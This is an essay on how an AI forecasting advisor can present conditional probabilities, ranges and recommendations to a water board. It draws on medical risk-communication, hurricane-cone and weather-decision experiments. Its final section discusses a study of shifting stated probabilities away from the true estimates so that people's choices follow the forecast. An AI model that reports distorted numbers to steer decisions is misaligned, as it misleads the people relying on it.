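Suppose the advisor writes that emergencies would occur in 25 of 100 summers without restrictions and in 155 of 1,000 summers with them. Both counts are right, but a hurried reader who compares only 25 and 155 concludes that restrictions make emergencies more likely. Psychologists call this denominator neglect. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining fracture risk to patients, lists it among the main obstacles to understanding numerical probabilities.

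Bonner and colleagues recommend using the same small denominator throughout, since people understand and remember numbers out of 100 better than numbers out of 10,000. A denominator of 100 is awkward for the water forecast, because 15.5 of 100 summers includes half a summer. The advisor could use 31 of 200 summers and 50 of 200 instead. For a plain comparison, though, the experts favour percentages over counts, because each percentage is a single number.

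They advise against the "1 in X" format altogether, because the denominator changes between options and a larger number means a smaller risk. The authority's figures would become "1 in 4" without restrictions and roughly "1 in 6" with them, and rounding distorts the second figure.

"1 in X" also makes risks seem larger. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, counted 22 findings that compared it with percentages or formats such as "10 in 100". In 16 of them, people saw the "1 in X" risk as more likely or worried more about it, although in two of those the effect appeared only under some conditions. Bonner and colleagues describe the effect as small but consistent.

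The "1 in X" format can also change decisions. Pighin et al. (2023) gave people a choice between a sure loss and a gamble, and found that the format could lead them to pick the option with the worse average result. The effect disappeared when one option was clearly better than the other. A "1 in 4" would therefore probably do little harm when a board's decision is easy, but boards seldom commission forecasts for such decisions.

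Both branches also need to cover the same time span. Over one summer, the probability of an emergency is 25% without restrictions and 15.5% with them. Over ten summers, the probability of at least one emergency is 94% without restrictions and 81% with restrictions every year, if the chances stay the same and each summer is independent of the last. The ten-summer figures make a shortage look almost inevitable either way. An advisor that compared one summer with restrictions to ten summers without them would set 15.5% against 94% and exaggerate the benefit of restrictions.

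Researchers have hardly tested which time span is best. Benda and colleagues found one study of how the span affects people's choices, and its results were inconsistent. The board votes on one summer, so the forecast should cover that summer.

### Shortages avoided or summers survived

The advisor can describe the same outcome as a loss or a gain. Restrictions lower the chance of a shortage over the summer from 25% to 15.5%, or they raise the chance of avoiding one from 75% to 84.5%. The absolute difference is 9.5 percentage points either way, but the relative change is a 38% cut in the first case and a 13% rise in the second.

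Benda and colleagues rate the evidence as strong that people find a treatment more attractive when they read how much it reduces the chance of a bad outcome than when they read how much it raises the chance of a good one. That rating rests on three findings, one of which, from a small sample, showed no effect. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* describes another small trial, with 91 students and patients in Split, Croatia. Whether the wording was positive or negative made no difference to how effective participants thought a treatment was, how ready they were to use it, or how well they understood the summary. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest effect. Trevena and colleagues had already noted that framing effects in medicine vary by situation, which seems the safest conclusion.

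An advisor that can't predict the effect of a frame should show both frames. A little direct evidence supports this. In a trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, described by Benda and colleagues, readers picked the better treatment less often when they saw only survival rates than when they saw death rates or both rates together. However, the version with both rates also included the relative reduction.

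### Icon arrays and bar charts

An icon array is a grid of small figures, with the affected cases coloured. For the water authority, each icon could represent a summer. There would be two grids of 200 icons, one with 50 coloured for no restrictions and one with 31 coloured for restrictions.

Without the uncoloured icons, the reader compares 50 emergencies with 31 and never sees the 150 and 169 uneventful summers. Benda and colleagues report strong evidence that pictures that show only the people affected make a treatment seem more effective and make people more willing to take it. A bar chart whose axis stops just above the taller bar has the same effect. Charting software often cuts the axis there by default, so an advisor that produces a chart should check that the axis runs from 0% to 100%.

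There is moderate evidence that even a pair of complete icon arrays makes people more willing to act than the numbers alone, whereas ordinary bar charts don't seem to have this effect. People also preferred bar charts in seven of eight comparisons, and they liked charts with the numbers printed on them.

It isn't clear which kind of chart people understand best. In two studies, the same team asked parents about the risks and benefits of a drug. Parents gave better answers with icon arrays than with text or a table in one study, but did best with the table in the other. Pie charts were the worst of several formats in a third study. In a fourth, pie charts and icon arrays both worked better than bar charts, though its bar charts were more cluttered. For a board with two options, a small table is enough, and a full-length bar chart with printed percentages is a reasonable addition.

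### Why the advisor shouldn't build a simulator

An AI system can write an animation in seconds. It could give each board member a screen that shows one summer after another, with some turning red, and a slider for the reservoir level. Such a display used to require a programmer, which made people ask whether they needed the display.

Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, looked for evidence that such graphics help. Of 181 studies of graphics for health probabilities, only 24 included animation or interaction. Some graphics let people experience the odds. In one study, participants clicked a spinner whose dial was divided according to how many patients improve, stay the same or have side effects. Other graphics moved icons around to convey randomness, or highlighted parts of a picture in turn.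 Still others asked people to draw the chart themselves or adjust their own risk factors in a calculator.

Compared with still pictures, animated and interactive displays mostly made no difference to what people knew, how large they thought the risk was, or what they intended to do. But in one study, people performed worse with moving icons than with still ones, and preferred the still ones. In another, people who built their own graph were worse at choosing the best treatment, and the researchers called their design "cool but counterproductive". The main study to find a benefit had only 36 participants, all university students. Several others that found a benefit compared an animation with numbers alone, so a still picture might have done as well.

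Ancker and colleagues included only displays that had been compared with a standard one, so they acknowledge that better designs may exist. "Insufficient evidence" is a fair verdict, and it also applies to proposals for AI tools that let users explore hundreds of simulated futures.

Simulated experience can also mislead by chance. If a board member watches ten simulated summers with restrictions and ten without, there is about a 20% chance that they will see more emergencies with restrictions than without, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate. Thousands of runs would remove this problem, but no one would watch that many, and summarizing them would replace the simulated experience with a chart.

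### From patients to a water board

All of this evidence comes from medicine, mostly from people imagining themselves as patients. None of the studies that Cochrane reviewed included policy makers, and none measured what people later did. Benda and colleagues could draw no conclusion about whether the format affects readers' trust. Results can be less clear even for decisions closely related to treatment, such as whether to join a clinical trial. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle and Gillies, 2020) found seven experiments on explaining the risks of joining a trial. All seven used imaginary trials, and their results conflicted too much to show a best method.

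The effect of relative differences is the finding most likely to apply outside medicine. It appears in many studies, it affects health professionals as much as patients, and the arithmetic that causes it is the same in other fields, such as drought forecasting. The preference for bar charts may well not carry over, but that wouldn't matter much.

Making Numbers Meaningful searched for studies published up to 2020, before patients could ask ChatGPT about a prescription, so its evidence can't settle how people understand risks when they can question the source. A leaflet gives everyone the same format, but when people ask an AI system, the wording of their question shapes the format of the answer. A member who asks "How much would restrictions cut the risk?" will probably be told 38%, while one who asks "How often would we have to do this to prevent one shortage?" will probably be told ten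 or eleven summers. Two members could leave separate chats with accurate numbers from the same forecast and opposite views of it. The advisor can make this less likely by starting every answer with the same pair of probabilities before addressing the specific question.

### A table for the board

The advisor's comparison could look like this:

**Estimated effect of the board's decision on this summer, 1 May to 30 September**

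| | Restrict water use for the whole period | Impose no restrictions in the period | Difference with restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency shortage | 15.5% | 25% | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Chance of no emergency shortage | 84.5% | 75% | 9.5 percentage points higher |
| Days with restrictions | 153 | 0 | 153 more |

*Percentages refer to summers like this one. For example, 25% means that an emergency would occur in about 25 of 100 such summers.*

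The period appears once, in the title, so that it applies to both options. Readers can tell from the word "effect" that these figures don't come from comparing past summers. Each column heading is a choice the board can make, so the condition stays next to the number even if someone photographs a single column.

The table gives probabilities as percentages because readers are only comparing them. The note underneath explains what the percentages count with one example, rather than restating every figure, because Bonner and colleagues found no advantage in giving every risk in both formats. The second row balances the positive and negative framing but adds no information, so it can be the first thing cut if space is short.

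The last column gives the difference in percentage points, so readers don't have to subtract. It omits the relative difference, which would favour restrictions, and the number needed to treat, which people understand poorly.

The row for days is based on the "fact box", a simple table of a drug's benefits and harms that has improved people's understanding and decisions in experiments. A table that listed only shortages would make restrictions seem harmless. If the authority has better measures of the harm, such as lost income for garden centres, it should add them.

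The table doesn't show how uncertain the 9.5 is. AI forecasters seem to be better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size, so the number in the last column may be the least reliable on the page. Benda and colleagues found no study on how to display uncertainty about the difference between two probabilities, so medical research offers no tested way to show it.

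## Drawing the range of outcomes: evidence from hurricane and weather maps

Besides asking whether there will be a shortage, the board may ask how low the reservoir could fall. The answer is a range, which an advisor will probably want to draw. Much of the evidence on how people read drawn ranges concerns the "cone of uncertainty" that the US National Hurricane Center has published since 2002. The cone shows an unconditional forecast, but people could easily misread a range of reservoir levels in the same ways they misread the cone.

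### How the Hurricane Center builds the cone

The National Hurricane Center forecasts where the middle of a storm will be at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. It places an imaginary circle around each position and outlines all the circles to form the cone. The Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* (2026) explains that each circle is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours to 200 nautical miles (370 km) at five days, because forecasts are less accurate further ahead.

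At any one of those times, there is about a one-in-three chance that the storm's centre will be outside its circle, even if the forecasts are as accurate as usual. According to the National Hurricane Center's 2024 definition, the whole five-day track stays inside the cone roughly 60% to 70% of the time. That share is so high, even though the storm could leave its circle at any of eight times, partly because a storm that follows the expected path but runs late can be outside its circle and still inside the cone.

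Forecasters draw the cone using the same set of circles for every storm in the same ocean that season, so they don't widen it for a storm they find hard to predict. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, many of its possible tracks ran up either the east coast or the west coast, and the cone couldn't show that split.

The cone also covers only the path of the storm's centre, while wind and flooding reach much further. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*, gives the example of Hurricane Ian, which killed at least 161 people in 2022. Ian came ashore near Fort Myers less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. The landfall was still near the cone's right-hand edge, but the storm surge flooded the coast well beyond that edge, as far south as Naples.

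### The 2026 changes

The National Hurricane Center (2026) has added inland watches and warnings to the map, which used to show them only along the coast. A watch goes out about 48 hours before dangerous conditions could arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. Inland areas can suffer badly, as they did in 2024, when Hurricane Helene's floods killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina.

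The Center is also testing a second cone, meant to contain 90% of storm positions instead of 67%. Widening the old cone to reach 90% would put many more people inside a cone year after year, often with nothing happening to them. The new method instead separates errors in timing, when a storm arrives earlier or later than forecast, from drift to the left or right of the forecast track. Timing errors tend to be larger, especially four or five days ahead, but a circle allows equally for both. The experimental cone therefore uses ellipses, which are long in the direction of travel and narrow across it. It contains far more of the possible positions but is only slightly wider than the old cone.

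The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time, but the actual coverage depends on how it scales the ellipses. An ellipse sized to cover exactly 90% of timing errors along the track and 90% of direction errors across it would contain only about 74% of positions, because a storm can miss in either way. This figure assumes that the two errors are independent and normally distributed. The Center took public comments on the design until 30 November 2026.

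A 90% cone should surprise fewer people than a 67% one, but those who think nothing can happen beyond its edge will still sometimes be wrong.

### How people misread the cone

In 2019, Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*, showed the map to 2,847 Florida residents and asked a series of true-or-false questions. Many people wrongly accepted these statements:

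| Statement about the map or cone | Share who wrongly accepted it |
|---|---|
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The map shows the size of the storm | 44% |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |

Only 18% answered all four questions about the cone itself correctly. But someone who guessed would get each question wrong half the time, so the 48% could mean that nearly half of the respondents held the false belief or that most of them were guessing. The 58% is harder to explain by guessing. The dotted part showed the last two days of the forecast, and the 2026 map uses a single shade instead.

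The survey's respondents were paid and recruited online, and 60% were under 35. They were also better educated than Floridians in general, but that doesn't seem to have helped, since people with more education did worse on some questions. Some answers suggest that respondents hadn't looked at the key. More said they would be "most worried" by the letter D, for a tropical depression, than by M, for a major hurricane.

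Experiments give clearer evidence of the containment effect, in which people treat the edge of the drawn region as the limit of the danger. Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, asked Colorado students whether to evacuate a coastal town as a hurricane approached. When shown the cone, the students evacuated nearly every town well inside it but only 8% of the towns beyond it, and they switched from "go" to "stay" almost exactly at the edge. This happened even though the students had been told that the region held 67% of the predicted paths. Only eight students completed this experiment, though each made more than 200 decisions. In a follow-up, Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) found the same sharp drop at the edge when they asked people whether a place needed to evacuate or prepare.

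People also mistake a wide cone for a big storm. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017), 179 students in Utah saw possible hurricane tracks drawn either as a cone or as a set of separate lines. Of those who saw the cone, 70% said it showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of those who saw the lines. The cone widens because forecasters become less certain about the path over time, but only 39% of the cone group said the picture showed this, compared with 53% of the lines group.

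On a hurricane map, readers can mistake the width of the forecast band for the size of the storm. A chart of reservoir levels has no geography, so this mistake is less likely there. But a board member who sees the band widen towards September might still think the drought will get worse, when the advisor only means that September is harder to predict than May.

### Separate tracks, still and moving

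Meteorologists usually make forecasts by running a model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and they call the set of results an ensemble. Drawing each predicted track as its own line removes the cone's edge and can show whether the tracks fall into two groups, as Irma's did.

Drawing hurricane tracks as lines can also lead people to overestimate the damage at a place that a line happens to cross. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students a bundle of tracks and two oil rigs, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the bundle. The estimated chance of a correct answer was 99.7% when a line passed through that rig, but 64% when a line passed through the farther rig instead. The bias remained in a third experiment, which let students answer "equal damage".

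A University of Utah summary of this work, *Interpreting hurricane forecast displays can be difficult for general public* (2017), points out that forecasters decide how many lines to draw. A town between two lines on a map of 20 tracks might have a line through it on a map of 50, although its risk is the same. People who prepare only if a line crosses their town are reacting partly to the mapmaker's choice.

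Witt and Clegg replaced the lines with moving marks they call "zoomies". Eighteen small squares race from the storm towards the coast, and 12 stay within the area the cone would cover. In the evacuation experiment, students who saw the squares evacuated 39% of the towns beyond the cone's edge, compared with the 8% for the cone. Their decisions also changed more gradually with distance. Witt, Labe and colleagues again found that people saw more risk beyond the cone in a later study of animated tracks, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (2023). People's judgments also depended on whether the icons formed one group or two and how densely they were packed.

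It isn't clear that 39% is better than 8%. Witt and Clegg told students that both needless evacuations and missed storms were costly, but didn't say how costly, so there was no right number of towns to evacuate. Evacuating more places also fills the roads and produces more false alarms. The more gradual change is the better evidence for the squares, since the risk doesn't suddenly disappear at the cone's edge.

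The movement added very little. When Witt and Clegg tested moving squares against still lines with 39 students, evacuation rates for the outlying towns were about the same. Research on medical graphics also found little benefit from animation. Moving marks might cause less of the bias that lines create when they cross a town, but Witt and Clegg didn't test this.

An AI forecaster can avoid the problem by telling a town's residents the probability that damaging winds will reach them, so they don't have to estimate it from the position of a line. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, a paper on AI-generated storm ensembles, treats each run as a complete storm with its own track, strength and structure. The forecaster can therefore calculate the probability by counting the runs in which damaging winds reach the town. The water authority's equivalent is the probability that the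 reservoir will fall below its emergency level.

### Better-looking cones

Blurring the hard edge might help if the edge is what causes the trouble. In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast Path*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues tested this on 43 university students. One design had a blurred edge, and another used three shades of grey for the areas with a 33%, 50% and 67% chance of containing the storm's centre. For nine past storms, students divided 100 points among eight compass directions to show where they thought each storm would go. The researchers measured how far each answer was from the estimates of three experienced meteorologists.

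The average disagreement was 41.4 points with the official cone, 43.2 with the shaded one and 45.7 with the blurred one. The blurred design was slightly but significantly worse, perhaps because its pale grey was hard to see. Some students also thought a fuzzy edge meant a less urgent warning. But a few said the shading removed "a false sense of security". The task measured predictions of the path rather than feelings of safety, so the redesigns may have weakened the containment effect without improving the scores. The redesigns also changed the colours, text and key, so the study can't isolate the effect of the edge.

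The Hurricane Center's new inland warnings have had a modest effect. In surveys in Florida and Georgia, described in Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas* (2026), people who saw the new map were better at identifying areas under a watch, but no better at identifying areas under a warning. They also didn't see the storm as more dangerous or plan to do more to protect themselves. Teaching people where a watch applies has some value, but an agency shouldn't count on a redrawn map to make them act.

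Adding more numbers to a forecast graphic can make it harder to understand. Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, tested four draft graphics on 1,058 Floridians. Each draft included a table showing, for each region, the chance of landfall and the strongest intensity that could reasonably be expected. The intensity estimate is a conditional forecast because it applies only if the storm reaches that region. People who saw the official cone rated their own understanding at 3.98 out of 5, while those who saw the drafts rated theirs between 3.60 and 3.81. The difference was statistically significant for every draft except the simplest.

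There were few other differences between the drafts and the cone. In a second survey, after revisions, people understood some aspects of the intensity forecast better with the new graphics. Nearly 90% of respondents wanted at least some percentages in their weather forecasts. Eicher and colleagues also cite an experiment by Durbach and Stewart in which complete probability distributions overloaded people and led to poor decisions. People decided better when they saw only three points from the distribution or a few of its quantiles (levels that the outcome has a given chance of falling below, such as 10% or 50%).

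*Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, concludes that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, and that probabilities presented this way generally improve people's decisions. The evidence for these two conclusions is much broader than the evidence for any particular graphic. The experiments with cones and lines mostly used small groups of students who had never faced a hurricane, and they often measured how worried people were rather than whether they chose well.

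### The spread of outcomes and doubt about the probability

A drawn range can show a spread of outcomes, as the hurricane cone does for where the storm might go. It can also show how unsure the forecaster is about a probability, as in "a 25% chance, but it could be anywhere from 15% to 35%".

A die roll has a wide spread of outcomes, but we know that each face has a probability of one in six. Suppose two advisors each give the water authority a 25% chance of a shortage. The first has a century of good records, while the second has ten years of patchy ones and would accept almost any figure from 10% to 45%. If both advisors are calibrated, their forecasts support the same choice in a vote that can't wait. But a board relying on the second advisor has more to gain from paying for a better study, because the study is more likely to change the figure.

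Advisors can probably admit such doubt without losing much of their readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People noticed the uncertainty, but it lowered their trust in the numbers and the source only slightly. Most of the loss came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range. A review by Halvey, which Eicher and colleagues quote, concludes that numerical expressions of uncertainty maintain or increase trust.

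The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues dealt with uncertain facts, such as the current level of immigration. A range around a probability is harder to grasp because it expresses uncertainty about an uncertainty. Readers may take "25% (15% to 35%)" as a forecast of the reservoir's level, or remember only the end that suits their argument. The evidence on trust therefore supports giving a numerical range when the doubt matters, but it doesn't show that readers will understand the range.

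For a two-branch forecast, the advisor should give a range for the difference between the options, because the board's choice depends on that difference. The board can't work out this range by comparing the ranges for the two branches. If the advisor has overestimated the risk of drought, both probabilities are too high, but the difference between them may be nearly right. The advisor could write, for example, "Restrictions would lower the chance of a shortage by about 9.5 percentage points, and estimates from 4 to 15 points are plausible." The range should appear in a sentence next to the estimate, because showing it as a shaded band on a chart of reservoir levels would give readers two kinds of range to tell apart.

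### What to draw for the reservoir

Suppose the authority declares an emergency if the reservoir falls below 20% of its capacity at any time in the summer. The advisor's forecasts for the lowest level of the summer are these:

| | No restrictions | Restrictions all summer |
|---|---|---|
| One chance in ten of falling below | 8% full | 15% full |
| Even chance of falling below | 33% full | 40% full |
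| One chance in ten of staying above | 57% full | 62% full |
| Chance of falling below 20% full (an emergency) | 25% | 15.5% |

The board can already answer most of its questions from this table. It gives three points from each distribution, in line with Durbach and Stewart's result, and states the probability for every figure. The Hurricane Center's map of possible storm surge flooding is similar. It shows the depth that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding at each place, which the Center describes as a reasonable worst case. For the reservoir, "one chance in ten of falling below 8%" is safer than "worst case: 8%", which would make 8% look like a hard limit.

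If the board wants a picture, the advisor has several options, and each risks a different error:

| Picture | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Solid band from 8% to 57% full | The reader thinks that the level can't go below 8% |
| Band that fades at the edges | The reader can't see where it ends, or thinks that a faint part isn't urgent |
| Band that widens from May to September | The reader thinks that the drought is getting worse |
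| Separate lines for possible summers | The reader gives too much weight to one line that dips below the emergency level |
| Dots for equally likely outcomes | The reader takes the lowest dot for the worst case |

If a band showing the level through the summer contains 80% of the possible levels on each date, the chance that the level stays inside it all summer is less than 80%. The level is also more likely to drop below 20% at some point than to be below 20% on any particular day, so the band can make an emergency look less likely than it is. A picture of the summer's lowest level avoids both problems, but it doesn't show when the low point would come.

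Two bands side by side can also hide the effect of the board's choice. Here they run from 8% to 57% and from 15% to 62%. They are wide mainly because of uncertainty about rainfall, which the vote doesn't affect, but a board member who sees so much overlap may decide that restrictions hardly matter. The advisor can simulate each possible summer twice, with and without restrictions, and report the average gain, which in this example is about six percentage points of the reservoir's capacity.

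For this decision, dots are probably the best choice. The advisor would draw two columns of 20 dots on the same scale, from empty to full, with a line across both at the emergency level. Five dots would fall below the line without restrictions and three with them. The advisor should place the dots at the forecast's quantiles instead of picking 20 simulated summers at random, because a sample that small can make restrictions look useless or harmful by chance.

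This recommendation is a judgment based on the hurricane experiments, which didn't test such a chart. Dots have no outline that a reader could take for a limit, and the reader can count them. They can still tempt people to focus on one dot, as Padilla and colleagues' students focused on one line, so the caption should direct attention to the count and warn about the lowest dot:

> Each dot is one of 20 equally likely estimates of the reservoir's lowest level this summer. If the board imposes no restrictions from 1 May to 30 September, five dots are below the emergency line (a 25% chance). If it restricts water use for the whole period, three dots are below it (a 15.5% chance, shown to the nearest dot). The level could fall below the lowest dot.

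## Deciding whether to add a recommendation

A board that has seen the forecast will probably ask the advisor what to do. To answer, the advisor needs to know how bad an emergency would be and how much the board minds a summer of restrictions.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose the board puts the cost of an emergency at $100 million and the cost of a summer of restrictions at $6 million, mostly in lost business and dead gardens. The expected cost of each option is what it would cost on average over many summers like this one:

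- With restrictions: $6 million + 0.155 × $100 million = $21.5 million
- Without restrictions: 0.25 × $100 million = $25 million

Restricting is cheaper by $3.5 million, which is also the board's regret if it misreads the forecast and votes the other way. In general, acting pays when the fall in probability times the loss exceeds the cost of acting:

(probability without action − probability with action) × loss > cost

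Here, restrictions avoid $9.5 million of expected damage (0.095 × $100 million). The answer changes if restrictions cost more than $9.5 million, if an emergency would cost less than about $63 million, or if restrictions lower the risk by less than 6 percentage points. The advisor can't rule out the last case, because its plausible range for the reduction starts at 4 points.

A simpler rule, which works if acting removes the danger completely, is to act whenever the probability of harm exceeds the cost divided by the loss, here 6%. Restrictions only reduce the danger. In a normal summer, the chance of a shortage without restrictions is 10%, so a board following the simpler rule would restrict. But restrictions lower that chance by only 5 points, so the board would spend $6 million to avoid $5 million of expected damage. In a dry summer, the same restrictions avoid $20 million. A board that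 knew in advance which kind of summer was coming would restrict only in dry ones, at an average cost of $20.8 million. A perfect seasonal outlook is therefore worth up to $0.7 million to the board.

The $100 million and $6 million figures are the board's, so a member can dispute them and still accept every number in the forecast. A member who thinks an emergency would cost only $50 million should vote against restrictions, because they would prevent just $4.75 million in expected damage, less than the $6 million they cost. Expected cost also treats a $100 million loss as exactly 100 times as bad as a $1 million loss. An authority that would go bankrupt from a $100 million loss could reasonably pay more than $9.5 million for the same reduction in risk.

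### Probabilities and advice in the road-salting game

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested whether people choose better with a probability, a recommendation or both. Participants played a game adapted from one that Roulston, Bolton and colleagues devised for *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. The player runs a road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Salting the roads costs $1,000 a day, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night costs $6,000. Salt prevents all the damage, so by the simple rule the player should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 17%.

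*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results. In the first experiment, 304 students saw a temperature forecast for each night. Some also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a count ("20 out of 100 days like this"). Others saw advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule.

| Added to the temperature forecast | Average daily loss compared with the best policy | Trust in the forecast (1 to 5) |
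|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| Advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Count of days | $205 | 2.82 |

The $37 gap between advice and nothing was not statistically significant. The table covers only the students who began with a run of fairly accurate forecasts, about half of the total. Among those who began with poor forecasts, the format made no significant difference, so probabilities may not help an advisor that has already lost its readers' confidence.

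Probabilities also had a weakness when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, where students who saw them salted less often than students who didn't. A 20% chance may have seemed too small to spend money on. Only two of the 155 students who saw probabilities described comparing the cost of salting with the penalty, which is how to find the threshold.

In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the advice to some students, either with the arithmetic or by describing its long-run benefits. Neither explanation improved their results. Students with unexplained advice made fewer mistakes near the threshold than students without advice (35% against 41%), but they didn't save a significant amount of money.

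The third experiment combined advice with probabilities. Compared with a temperature forecast alone, advice plus a percentage saved students $87 a day, and advice plus a count saved them $67. In the first experiment, percentages or counts without advice had saved about $50 when forecasts were accurate. The combination therefore looks best, but the third experiment had no group given probabilities alone, so this comparison is between different sets of students.

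LeClerc also credits the combination of advice and a percentage with getting people to act at low probabilities, but his figures don't support this. On days just above the threshold, students given both failed to salt 60% of the time, compared with 55% for students given only the temperature.

Adding probabilities to a forecast can have little benefit. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), students decided whether to close schools for snow, losing 2 points for each closure. Adding a probability to the snowfall forecast reduced their average shortfall from the best choice only from 1.47 points to 1.43. But numbers don't seem to hurt people who are bad at maths. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) reports three more studies with the salting game, in which people with better number skills chose better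 whatever the format, but numerical forecasts didn't substantially harm any group.

### False alarms

The salting advice may have failed because it so often looked wrong. Over 60 days of accurate forecasts, the computer recommended salting on 42, and on 25 of those the temperature stayed above freezing. The average student gave up on the advice after three days.

One remedy is to recommend action less often. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this on 388 students, using a $5,000 penalty that made 20% the correct threshold for salting. The computer recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and some students in each group also saw that chance as a percentage.

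Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% only reduced false alarms from 64% of salting recommendations to 60%, and it didn't significantly change how well students chose or how often they followed the advice. Showing the percentage alongside advice at the correct threshold worked better. It lowered the average daily cost from $1,050 to $991 (perfect play would have cost $920), and students followed the advice more often.

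A water advisor faces the same temptation to hold back a recommendation until it is likely to look right. Without restrictions, the chance of an emergency in a given summer is 25%, so even a sound recommendation to restrict water use will usually seem unnecessary afterwards. The advisor should still make the recommendation and state the 25% chance alongside it.

### A game in which plain advice helped

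Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a more favourable result for advice. In their game, 240 students played 100 rounds, each time choosing between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for half the students and 75 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round, but everyone knew that it averaged 50%. A student with no other information should always pay if the cost is 25 and always take the risk if it is 75. This strategy is the default in the table, which shows how often students chose the better option in each round.

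| Information for the round | Default was better (cost 25; cost 75) | Leaving the default was better (cost 25; cost 75) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70%; 77% | 28%; 22% |
| Advice | 87%; 86% | 68%; 62% |
| Probability | 78%; 81% | 94%; 88% |
| Both | 83%; 83% | 91%; 82% |

Advice was better than probabilities at getting people to stick with the default, but probabilities were much better at getting them to leave it. Giving people both achieved most of the gain from each.

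Advice alone helped here and not in the salting game because students in the salting game already had a temperature forecast. That forecast closely tracks the chance of freezing, so the advice gave them less new information. The salting advice also looked wrong far more often. If the token game's probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, its advice to leave the default would have proved wrong only about one time in eight. Each false alarm in the token game also made students less likely to follow a later forecast that called for leaving the default, and the effect was larger when they had advice without a probability. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the advice worked had no clear effect on their choices, as LeClerc also found.

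The authority's default is to leave water unrestricted, as it did in 69% of past summers. A recommendation to restrict goes against that default, and among recommendations given without a probability, people followed this kind least. The exact percentages won't carry over to a board that votes once a year, because all of these experiments used students who made the same small decision dozens of times. But in all of them, a recommendation worked better with the probability next to it.

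### Shifting the number to steer the choice

Even with both, many people chose badly, and an advisor could respond by changing the number. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people give small probabilities too much weight in their choices and large ones too little. A standard formula for the weight is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

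Here p is the probability and γ measures the distortion, with 1 meaning none. At γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a 25% risk gets a weight of about 29% and a 15.5% risk gets about 22%, so the 9.5-point benefit of restrictions shrinks to 7.5 points. If restrictions cost $8 million, the board should impose them, but members who chose by these weights would vote against them.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tried inverting the formula, so that the weight of the stated number would match the true probability. The advisor would then state 25% as about 19% and 15.5% as about 9%. The researchers showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people acted as loan officers and saw forecasts of whether borrowers would repay. Each person saw 20 cases, with numbers from one of five methods.

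Calibrating the model barely changed how closely people's choices followed its forecasts. Also shifting the calibrated numbers produced a significantly higher correlation between forecasts and choices than calibration alone in both settings. People reported about the same trust with or without the shift.

A higher correlation means that people's ratings followed the forecasts more closely, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions about which picnics to cancel. Shifting also spreads the numbers out, which can raise the correlation without improving anyone's decisions.

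The best argument for shifting a forecast is that it is meant to inform a person, and an accurate number that leads to the wrong response doesn't do that. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) offers some support, from an experiment in which 300 novices practiced judging whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer, alongside an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious for the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. When they later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. But the experiment aimed to train people's own judgment, so it is weaker evidence for shifting a forecast given to a board that just wants to know its risk this summer.

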